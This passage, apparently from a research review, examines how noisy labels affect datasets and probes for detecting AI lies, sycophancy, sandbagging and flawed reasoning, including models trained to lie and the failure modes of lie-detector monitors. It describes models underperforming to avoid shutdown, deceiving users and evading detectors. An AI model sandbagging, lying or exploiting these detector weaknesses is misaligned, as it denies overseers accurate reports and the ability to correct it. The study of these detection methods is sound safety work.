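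Rollouts also leave the probe's target unchanged. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* proves that with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible probe trained on final labels would learn the average chance of success for each pattern of activations. Rollouts estimate the same chance directly, one partial trace at a time. Like repeated sampling, they help most when new problems are scarce.

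The estimates are also noisy. If the true success rate is 20%, eight independent rollouts will all fail 17% of the time. The researchers took 815 of the 4B model's traces that were lost at one step and labelled them twice, using different numbers of rollouts. 84 of them received a different failure type the second time.

This noise may partly explain why probes did poorly at finding the step where a trace was lost. A probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it 46% of the time, as did a rule that used only the trace's length and predicted a late step. A search using rollouts came within two steps 80% of the time, but it used the same rollouts that had defined the correct step. It checked an average of 6.6 points per trace with four to eight rollouts each, or roughly 26 to 53 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens.

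### Step-level labels

A step-level label records whether a step is valid, so it can identify a flawed solution even if the final answer is right. Reliable step labels are hard to get, however. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution and brought in up to two more when the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. The first three experts had agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The remaining labels are probably accurate, but the dataset leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a probe would have to classify in use.

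Language models are cheaper judges, but their quality varies widely. Mang and colleagues compared them using the F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most flawed solutions and raises few false alarms. Against expert labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90. In a separate comparison, an existing model trained to score reasoning steps scored 0.38, and a 4-billion-parameter model with a list of common flaws in its prompt scored 0.55. A similar model, trained to apply a marking scheme written for each problem, scored 0.69. Having Gemini judge every step would have taken about 200 calls per problem, while writing the marking scheme took one.

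Using such judges to remove flawed solutions from the correct class could help considerably. Suppose 32% of the right answers have faulty reasoning, as on OlympiadBench, and a judge rejects 90% of those along with 10% of the sound solutions. The flawed share then falls to 5%, or to 21% if the judge catches only half of the flawed solutions.

A judge's mistakes may also follow a pattern that a probe can learn. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined an automatic proof grader whose scores were more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. The grader tended to reward polished structure and technical vocabulary even when the argument had a fatal gap. A probe trained on its labels could learn to detect polish, much as a probe trained on keyword labels can learn to detect length.

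High agreement on average scores doesn't solve this problem, because a probe learns from individual labels. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), another automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with human marks, but the paper still recommends human checks on individual solutions. Automatic labels can also be poor at locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores on *ProcessBench* for a model trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

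Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured the token use and reliability of step judges. Their system rewrites a solution as a chain of steps, has language models judge each one, and withholds the answer if the chain fails. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, it used about 45,000 output tokens per problem, 8.5 times as many as solving the problem once. The system's judges accepted 105 chains, of which 92 had the right answer, but an outside language model rejected 25 of those 92.

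Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the outside model was given a shortened version of each chain and no human checked its verdicts. Different judges also disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.57 for a pair of proprietary models but close to 0 for two pairs of open ones. The open models accepted about 90% of the chains, which tends to lower kappa, but they also disagreed on which chains to reject.

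A more basic problem is that step labels describe the text, while probes read the computation behind it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks by rewarding correct answers. They cut its reasoning short at each token and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. On 18 of the tasks, that probability barely changed. In such cases, a faulty step may not have affected the answer, and a sound step is weak evidence that the model reached it by sound reasoning.

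Researchers could test how much this matters with the solutions in *ProcessBench*, which names the open model that wrote each one. They could run each model on its own solutions, train a probe on final-answer labels, and compare the probe's scores for three groups: sound solutions, flawed solutions with right answers, and solutions with wrong answers. If the flawed solutions with right answers scored like those with wrong answers, the calculated limits on AUROC would be about right. If they scored like the sound solutions, the probe would be predicting whether the answer is right without detecting faulty reasoning.

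## Lies labelled by a changed answer

A false statement is a lie only if the model knew it was false. To find lies, researchers often compare two answers to the same question, one given neutrally and one under pressure. They label the second a lie if it is worse, or closer to what the user seems to want. But a model that is unsure of an answer will sometimes change it at random, and this rule counts some of those changes as lies.

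Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, encountered this problem in a dataset of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Their 12 settings gave models a reason to say something false. In one, the model solves chess problems and learns that too high a rating will lead to its permanent shutdown. In another, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model may choose that answer because of the star but give a different reason. Others test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. A variant, self-sycophancy, tests whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

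### Inferring a lie from an outcome

The first labels came from signals such as a drop in the model's performance under pressure, or more agreement with the user after a hint. Hopkins and colleagues inspected the examples and found these labels noisy. A hint sometimes changes an answer at random, either towards the user's view or away from it. The labelling rule counted every change towards the user's view as sycophancy and ignored changes away from it.

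The researchers then had GPT-5 judge the examples, and about 25% of the labels changed. The changes were concentrated in sycophancy and self-sycophancy. They report 46% "label instability" for self-sycophancy, apparently the share of labels that the judge reversed.

These percentages reflect both chance and disagreement over what counts as a lie, since the judge often decided that agreeing with a user was not one. The judge may also have left some random changes labelled as lies, because a neutral answer that conflicts with a later one looks the same whether the model gave way to the user or guessed twice with different results.

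According to the appendix, the judge received the conversation, any available records about the task, and a list of definitions. It was instructed to look for statements that conflict with the evidence or the known answer, and for denials of an ability the model had shown. It was also instructed not to infer intent and not to count honest mistakes as lies. The last two rules are hard to reconcile, because an honest mistake also conflicts with the known answer.

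Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 from five candidates by comparing each one's verdicts with a human annotator's. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, eight of ten factual lies and seven of ten unfaithful explanations. Agreement on all ten examples is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. The comparison included no self-sycophancy examples, although nearly half of the self-sycophancy labels were unstable.

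### Subtracting the opposite change

The changes that the first rule excluded can help estimate how many of its positives were random. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions twice, first neutrally and then with a hint that names one answer.

| First answer | Hinted answer the second time | Another answer the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answer | 230 | 70 |
| Another answer | 100 | 600 |

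The rule labels the 100 answers that changed towards the hint as sycophantic. Another 70 answers changed away from the hint, which deference to the user can't explain. If random changes are equally common in both directions, they could account for 70 of the 100 positives, and the hint would account for the other 30. In general, if T answers change towards the hint and A change away from it, the estimated share of false positives is A/T.

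The symmetry holds if the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution when the hint has no effect. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to a particular question. A change towards the hint then has probability p(1 − p), and so does a change away from it, for any value of p. The counts still vary by chance, so the estimate of 30 in this example has a standard error of about 13.

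The correction for guessing works in a similar way, by using failed guesses to estimate how many succeeded. The two are even closer when written as rates. The share of hinted answers rose from 30% to 33%, so the hint persuaded

(0.33 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 4.3%

of the answers that would otherwise have differed from it. This is the formula for the known share, (p − c)/(1 − c), with the 30% in place of the chance rate.

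*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) derives the same formula for cases such as a news channel's effect on voters. The formula gives the share persuaded only if the message pushes nobody the other way. If 20 of the 70 answers that moved away were reactions against the hint, only 50 changes in each direction would be random, so 50 of the positives would be real.

A successful hint also prevents some random changes away from the hinted answer, so the count of changes in that direction is slightly too low. The 70 changes imply about 73 without the hint at a persuasion rate of 4.3%, and would imply 140 at a rate of 50%.

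Like the correction for guessing, this method estimates a rate and can't identify the false cases.

### When no answer can move away

The symmetry applies to any number of options, but only if researchers choose the hint without looking at the model's first answer. Many experiments do not meet this condition. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a randomly selected option other than the model's first answer, so no answer can move away from the hint. For yes-or-no questions, such as those it takes from StrategyQA, every random change then counts as following the hint.

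With more than two options, researchers can instead count changes to the other unhinted options. On a four-option question, a model that abandons its first answer can switch to the hinted option or to either of two unhinted ones. If a random change is equally likely to land on any of the three, 70 changes to the unhinted options imply 35 random changes to the hint, so subtracting all 70 would remove too many.

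In general, M changes to unhinted options imply about M/(k − 2) random changes to the hint, where k is the number of options. Tempting wrong answers make this estimate unreliable, as they do the correction for guessing. If a model switches at random between the right answer and one tempting alternative, and the hint names that alternative, nearly all the random changes will be to the hint, and the correction will miss almost all of them.

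Keeping only questions the model first answers correctly, and then hinting at a wrong answer, also rules out changes away from the hint, but it keeps lucky guesses. In the earlier example of 1,000 four-option questions, 700 answers were right and about 100 of those were lucky. If the model ignores the hint and guesses again independently, about 75 of the lucky answers will become wrong, including 25 that match the hint. A label based on "right, then wrong" would count all 75 as sycophantic, even though the model never knew the answers.

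*CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions so that a model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps multiple choice but requires a correct answer in both of two option orders, which a blind guesser would manage only one time in 16. However, it counts a question as sycophantic if at least one stated wrong opinion changes the answer. If the answer had a 5% chance of changing at random with each of three opinions, 14% of the questions would count as sycophantic.

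### Asking again without the pressure

A more direct control is to ask the model to answer again without pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with eleven frontier models. Each test replayed a question, an answer and one line from the user, then asked for the answer again. The control deleted only the user's line. The effect of the line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it.

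In one condition, 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed without any pressure. If 30% had changed under pressure, the pressure would have added only 4 percentage points, and most of the answers labelled as giving in to it would have changed anyway.

Huang and Zhang also planted answers that a model gave only occasionally. Models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A lucky guess may be one of these occasional answers. When the model returns to its usual wrong answer, it appears to be abandoning something it knew.

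Removing every uncertain question would also remove real effects. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's own answers were divided than when all 21 repeated answers agreed. But questions with unanimous answers were much more common, and they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. A dataset built from them could therefore contain many real changes and fewer random ones.

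The control must match the wording closely, because other features of a prompt also change answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an answer in the user's objection made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Moving an instruction about the output format from the objection to the question made one model give way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions.

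They sampled 20 answers per question in each condition. A model that gives in to the user in 20% of samples would usually show no change under greedy decoding. Comparing a single pair of answers can therefore miss real sycophancy, as well as count random changes as sycophancy.

### Probes trained on changed answers

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained linear probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer. A user questioned each answer with words such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" For Gemma-3-4B, 21% of answers went from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. The 11% can't serve as a control for random changes because it includes deference. The user named no answer, so a model that gives way to doubt will change right and wrong answers alike. Subtracting the 11% from the 21% therefore doesn't show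 that about half of the changes from right to wrong were random.

The best probe on Gemma's main sequence of activations was 99.6% accurate. The probe's labels recorded whether a right answer became wrong, so this accuracy doesn't show that it distinguishes deference from a random change.

A probe could score well by detecting uncertainty. Suppose the model in the table is unsure about 280 of the 1,000 questions and randomly changes half of those answers, 70 in each direction. The hint changes another 30 answers, on questions where the model is otherwise sure. A probe that detected only uncertainty would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the changed-answer labels. A perfect detector of the hint's influence would have an AUROC of 0.65, because it would give the 70 random positives the same score as unchanged answers.

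In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) kept a science question only if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Duszenko says this guarantees that a model is abandoning knowledge if it later agrees with a wrong suggestion. A model guessing at random among four options would pass this filter only 2% of the time. But a model split evenly between the correct option and one other would pass 38% of the time, and it would often choose the wrong option without any suggestion.

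The labels for individual sentences are more robust. Duszenko had each model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it, and counted the sentence as committing the model to the user's wrong answer if including it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. If the sentence had no effect and the true accuracy was 50%, a drop that large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. A drop of at least 10 points, the lowest threshold Duszenko tested, would occur by chance 32% of the time.

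With the stricter labels, linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 74–85% in distinguishing these sentences from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so 50% is chance. Probes on activations did better than classifiers that used only the words, at least for sentences with large effects.

### Sandbagging and ignorance

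Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example to hide a dangerous ability during testing. A model that answers wrongly under pressure may be sandbagging, or it may not know the answer. A right answer without pressure doesn't prove that it knows, because that answer may be a lucky guess, in which case the model had no ability to hide.

In Hopkins and colleagues' chess example, the model chooses between two moves. If it guesses blindly, it has a 25% chance of choosing the right move without the shutdown threat and the wrong one with it, which the first rule would label as sandbagging. It is equally likely to choose the wrong move without the threat and the right one with it, so the same subtraction applies. But guessing can't explain most of the lies in their sandbagging settings, where lie rates exceeded 76% for every model tested.

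*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar check to models trained to underperform unless given a password. The password had to raise accuracy by at least 10 points, and the result had to be significant on McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. On 100 questions, 15 improvements and 5 declines would pass, with a p-value of about 0.04. A model with 25 improvements and 15 declines would also gain 10 points, but it would fail because the p-value is about 0.15.

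Forensic psychologists use another method, which relies on scores below chance. A person who doesn't know the answers to two-option questions should get about half right, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Asked repeatedly which of two sets of coins was worth more, he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is about 0.1%.

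The method needs many answers, and it misses people who fake ignorance by answering at random. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of people who fake ignorance do this. Partial sandbagging can also look like ignorance. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a two-option test, deliberately misses half of those and guesses on the other 40% of the questions, it will score 50% on average.

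Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small language models to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions in four subjects. None scored significantly below the 10% chance rate in any subject. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse than before but answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. Labelling by outcome would mark these correct answers as honest, although the model seems to have been following the instruction to do badly.

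The two models that ignored the instruction could avoid correct answers when told to choose the least likely option, and their accuracy fell to as low as 2–3% in some subjects. Scores below chance can therefore show that a model is avoiding correct answers, but a model may underperform in other ways.

A detector trained on sandbagging labels may just learn to recognise wrong answers. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a monitor that rates how suspicious a model's answers look. Wrong answers tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. They recommend controlling for correctness. In a probe's training set, this means including honest wrong answers in the negative class.

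### What the fine-tuned lie detectors learned

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied, rather than training activation probes. For the lie types used in training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. For other lie types, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 on its own lies with prompting alone.

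The main experiments used the judge's labels. Hopkins and colleagues did not compare detectors trained on the two sets of labels, so the results don't isolate the effect of label noise.

If label errors were unrelated to anything in the conversation, the score of 0.95 would mean that the two error rates add up to at most 10%, by the formula for errors in both classes. Errors that follow a pattern in the text could be much more common, because a detector can learn them. If the labels for the other lie types are about as noisy, random errors in the test labels can't explain why the detectors did so much worse on them.

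Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. A model that followed a star to the wrong option may not detect the star's influence when it explains its choice. Training it to report a lie would then teach it to recognise the setting rather than the lie. This would fit the finding that models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than whether they had lied themselves.

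Hopkins and colleagues also suggest, drawing on Smith and colleagues' criticism of deception labels, that some supposed lies are reflexes. An unsure model may agree with a user without planning to mislead, and a detector trained on such examples may learn only to recognise agreement. Hopkins and colleagues cite the unstable self-sycophancy labels as support for this. The explanation also fits the transfer results, because detectors did best on lies that resembled their training examples. Training on examples where a model denied being able to draw pictures with text characters helped to detect sandbagging in chess, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

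Finally, the pressure may change what the model believes. A model playing a company's press officer may treat the company's account as true while in that role. Its answer to a neutral question outside the role would then reflect a different belief, and a detector could match the labels by recognising the change of context.

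## Deception datasets that first check what the model believes

Some researchers check what a model believes to avoid labelling random changes in its answers as lies. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie only if the model's neutral answers about the same fact were consistent or correct. Asking several times makes a guess less likely to pass the check, but it doesn't show that the model still holds the same belief under pressure.

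### Three belief checks

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says neutrally. Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The belief check has three steps:

1. Ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure.
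2. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, ask two more questions that approach it indirectly.
3. If all the answers agree, treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, record "no belief" and don't count the example as a lie.

A language model judge works out which value of the proposition each answer implies, and a program compares the value stated under pressure with the model's belief. The comparison does not use the true value, so a model with a false belief can lie by saying something true. One group of examples has no belief check because the prompt supplies the facts.

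Ren and colleagues count failed belief checks together with refusals and evasive answers. The combined share was 34% for GPT-4o and 73% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so the share that failed the check can be at most 34% and 73% respectively. Larger models passed more often.

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench later in 2025, with lies from models that had been prompted or trained to lie. According to EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest using the same definition of lying, researchers ask the model a question several times without pressure, take a consistent answer as its belief, and look for later statements that contradict it. EleutherAI doesn't say how many answers must agree or how many questions fail the check. In the Harm Pressure part of Liars' Bench, the model must answer a multiple-choice question correctly under several harmless wordings,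 then wrongly when the prompt suggests that the right answer would help someone cause harm.

The third check comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a dataset called Varied Deception from trivia questions, after removing those with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, and paired it with one prompt that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying. They don't mention asking each question more than once, or report how many questions they dropped. The test set has about 5,000 examples.

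### How a guess passes the check

Suppose a model does not know whether a proposition is true and answers yes or no at random each time it is asked. Its second and third answers each match the first half the time, so all three agree a quarter of the time. The table gives the probability of passing other checks, assuming independent guesses.

| Check | Chance that a blind guesser passes |
|---|---|
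| Three yes-or-no answers agree | 25% |
| Five yes-or-no answers agree | 6% |
| Three yes-or-no answers are correct | 12.5% |
| Three answers to a four-option question are correct | 1.6% |
| One answer to a four-option question is correct | 25% |

The second row covers the case where the model also guesses on the two indirect questions in MASK's check on yes-or-no propositions. Varied Deception requires only one correct answer, but its trivia questions are open-ended, so blind guesses rarely succeed.

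Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no propositions and lies about 240 of them under pressure. It guesses on the other 400. If three agreeing answers are enough to establish a belief, 100 of those guesses will count as beliefs. Under pressure, the model will contradict about 50 of them, whether it guesses again or always gives the answer that the pressure favours. The dataset then labels 290 answers as lies, and 17% of those labels are wrong. Requiring five agreeing answers reduces the share of wrong labels to about 5%. Extra neutral questions don't help if the model repeats the same guess every time.

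MASK's results for small models look somewhat like guessing. Llama 3.2 1B was honest in 13.9% of examples and lied in 13.1%, and guessing on yes-or-no propositions would produce such a nearly even split. But this is weak evidence, because the much larger Llama 2 70B also had a nearly even split, at 28.3% and 26.7%.

Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it contradicted its belief even once. A model that had guessed on a yes-or-no belief check would almost always be counted as lying, because ten new guesses would all match the first only about once in a thousand times. The lying rate rose from 13% to 36% for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 33% to 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random answers could explain part of Llama's larger increase, although small models may also respond to pressure less consistently. Repeating the pressured question makes guesses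 more likely to count as lies, whereas repeating the neutral question has the opposite effect.

Cooney and colleagues also had a language model without safety restrictions check the answer keys for all the Harm Pressure examples from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A lie label can be correct even when the key is wrong, because a model that consistently gives one answer and then changes it under pressure has still contradicted itself. But models are probably less sure about badly written questions, and so more likely to change their answers by chance, which would explain why disputed keys are more common among the lies. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much these labels affected earlier results.

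### Models trained to lie

Researchers also study lying with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence without representing it as false.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and concluded that the evidence of belief was too weak in all of them to test a detector meant to support confident claims about what models believe. For three families, the creators had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Taylor and colleagues, who made one of these, wrote that their sandbagging models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. For three others, the creators had tested for hidden knowledge but couldn't rule out a learned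 response. The best evidence was for models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The survey doesn't rule out that the models have the beliefs in question.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Some invent academic citations, some deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, and some secretly assume the user's gender. Each reasons openly about its behaviour before answering, then denies it in the answer. The researchers used this reasoning to check what the model believed, and discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

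Such reasoning could also be a learned habit, because the training data included it. The researchers therefore tested whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the word for "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

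Luck can affect this test too, because a translation often has to use one gender or the other. An older organism, trained to believe that its users were women, still assumed they were men 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench organism trained to believe that its users were men assumed a man 49% of the time. If the untrained model would have done so 40% of the time anyway, then under the correction for guessing, the training accounts for only 15% of the other 60% of cases. Comparing each organism with its untrained original would show how much of the score comes from the model's default choice of gender.

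### Scores on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities:

- The **Apollo probe** is the instructed-honesty probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025.
- The **Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other topics, and uses the probabilities of the model's answers.

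The table gives median scores on prompted lies from Varied Deception and on lies from the trained organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. At its threshold, the Apollo probe was nearly useless on the trained organisms, even though it still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time. A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed what the lying model believed.

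Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained lies may still have false labels. By the formula for errors in both classes, the two error rates would have to add up to about 39% for random label errors to explain the Apollo probe's fall in AUROC, and to about 72% for them to explain the unrelated-questions classifier's. Both detectors were tested against the same labels, so random errors can't fully explain both falls.

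To help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behaviour, the researchers also gave the instructions for the gender behaviour as a prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it did poorly on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.90–0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

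One possible reason older detectors scored near chance on trained organisms was that the organisms weren't lying. These results make that explanation less convincing, because the same kinds of detector also do badly on organisms with better evidence of belief. The earlier success on prompted lies holds up better. Across 31 open models, the detectors generally did better on more capable ones, with rank correlations of 0.41–0.71.

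Cooney and colleagues also corrected one of the main results for the original Apollo probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe caught 96% of lies in a roleplaying dataset while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Their code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses, and fixing this reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. The mistake was unrelated to guesses or beliefs, and it doesn't affect AUROC.

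### Labels taken from the instruction

The Apollo probe's training data doesn't need a belief check, because the labels record whether the instruction was honest or deceptive. The model doesn't choose what to say, so a lucky guess can't make these labels false. It is unclear whether the instruction puts the model in a state that resembles real lying.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the type of factual statement explained only 2.5%. They didn't compare facts the model knew with facts it didn't, but the small effect of statement type suggests that checking the model's beliefs about the statements would make little difference.

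With the original instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's questions about well-known facts. Random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value this far below 0.5. The probe was picking up something that tended to be stronger in the honest responses. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure, chosen afterwards because it worked best on this dataset, raised the AUROC to 0.697.

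When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained probes on part of each test dataset, the probes reached at least 0.993 on the rest for nine of the ten datasets. If label errors were random, the two classes' error rates could add up to at most 1.4% in those nine datasets. Yet in Ren and colleagues' own check of 150 MASK examples, the automatic pipeline agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time. Some of those disagreements may concern evasive answers, which are neither honest nor lies. The others may follow a pattern that a probe can learn, as grading errors based on keywords or length do.

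Guesses can create false labels when researchers label responses by both instruction and outcome. In the contest, EleutherAI trained a probe on models that had all been told to lie, comparing the cases where they lied with those where they stayed honest. Suppose a model is told to lie on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It knows the answers to 600, lies on 480 of those and answers the other 120 honestly. On the remaining 400 it tries to lie but doesn't know which answer is false, so it gives the true answer by accident 200 times.

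Labelling by outcome would put those 200 failed lies in the honest class, making up 63% of its 320 examples. Requiring the model to first answer each question correctly three times under a neutral prompt would leave only about 50 of the 400 unknown questions. The model would accidentally tell the truth on half of those, and these answers would make up 17% of a smaller honest class. The belief check is therefore most useful here for keeping failed lies out of the honest class, since a model that tries to lie without knowing the answer may tell the truth by accident.

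### Keeping only what the model judges correctly

A similar filter works for tasks that don't involve lying. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether a probe can learn from very few examples of bad behaviour when examples of good behaviour are plentiful. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. They wanted to test the probe only where the model itself could recognise spam.

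They asked the model whether each email was spam and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". They kept a spam email only if the difference was above zero, and a legitimate email only if it was below zero. When the model is unsure, the difference is close to zero and could fall on either side of it. Suppose the model is unsure about 200 of 1,000 emails and judges the rest correctly. About 100 of the uncertain emails would pass by luck, making up about 11% of the roughly 900 emails kept.

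Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that their threshold lets uncertain cases through, and propose requiring a minimum difference in either direction. A difference of 0.1 means a 52% probability of "Yes" and 48% of "No", while a difference of 3 means 95% and 5%. Requiring a minimum difference would remove near-ties but not confident guesses.

The filter also leaves only spam emails with a difference above zero and legitimate emails with a difference below zero, so the model's own answer would have an AUROC of exactly 1 on the filtered test set. A probe that does well there can recover the model's judgement, but the test doesn't show whether the probe would catch spam that the model misjudges.

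For their second task, Tyagi and Heimersheim used MASK and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. This is stricter than Ren and colleagues' check, which accepts a consistent false belief, but it may not remove more false lies. In the example with 400 guessed propositions, only 50 would produce three correct answers, compared with 100 that would produce three matching answers. But if the pressure always favours the false answer, the model will change its answers to all 50, which produces the same number of false lies as before.

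False labels matter more when positive examples are scarce. If 17% of apparent lies are really guesses, a training set with five lies has a 61% chance of containing at least one guess. If only 5% are guesses, the chance is 23%. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with at most ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. But extra negatives can't correct an example wrongly labelled positive, so each positive example is worth checking carefully.

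### Changed beliefs and reflexes

Smith and colleagues raise objections that apply even if no guess passes the check. A belief check shows what a model says in a neutral context, but the label is correct only if the model still believes the same thing under pressure. To test whether a prompt can change a belief, they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this identity, which they take as a sign that the prompt had changed its belief. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt did change Gemini's belief, it is wrong to label "I am Qwen" as a lie, however often Gemini gave its real name beforehand.

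A different problem with MASK is that the model may treat the prompt's scenario as fiction, in which case it has no intention of misleading anyone. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped the character from the MASK prompt. Most of the models they tested also found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than real system prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts.

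Other false statements may be conditioned responses to a cue, which Smith and colleagues distinguish from deception chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs. They give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A belief check would not exclude this model, because the model answers neutral questions correctly and consistently. Telling the two apart requires changing the situation, for example what the listener already believes, and observing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

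A model that knowingly gives a wrong answer may not be trying to deceive. In an early version of Harm Pressure, the prompt told the model that a correct answer would help create a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. It knew the answer was wrong, but it probably would not have admitted this if it had meant to deceive.

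One reply is to leave intent out of the definition. Cooney and colleagues count any false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false in the context where it makes the statement. This avoids the question of whether the model has a plan, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that training on a cue might teach a model that the cue changes which answer is right, so that its wrong answer would match its belief at that moment.

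Ren and colleagues tried to keep their prompts from changing the model's beliefs by excluding any that claimed new evidence or set an obviously fictional or silly scene. They also asked GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o could usually recover its original belief. But the follow-up question changes the context again, so it can't show for certain what the model believed when it gave the false answer.

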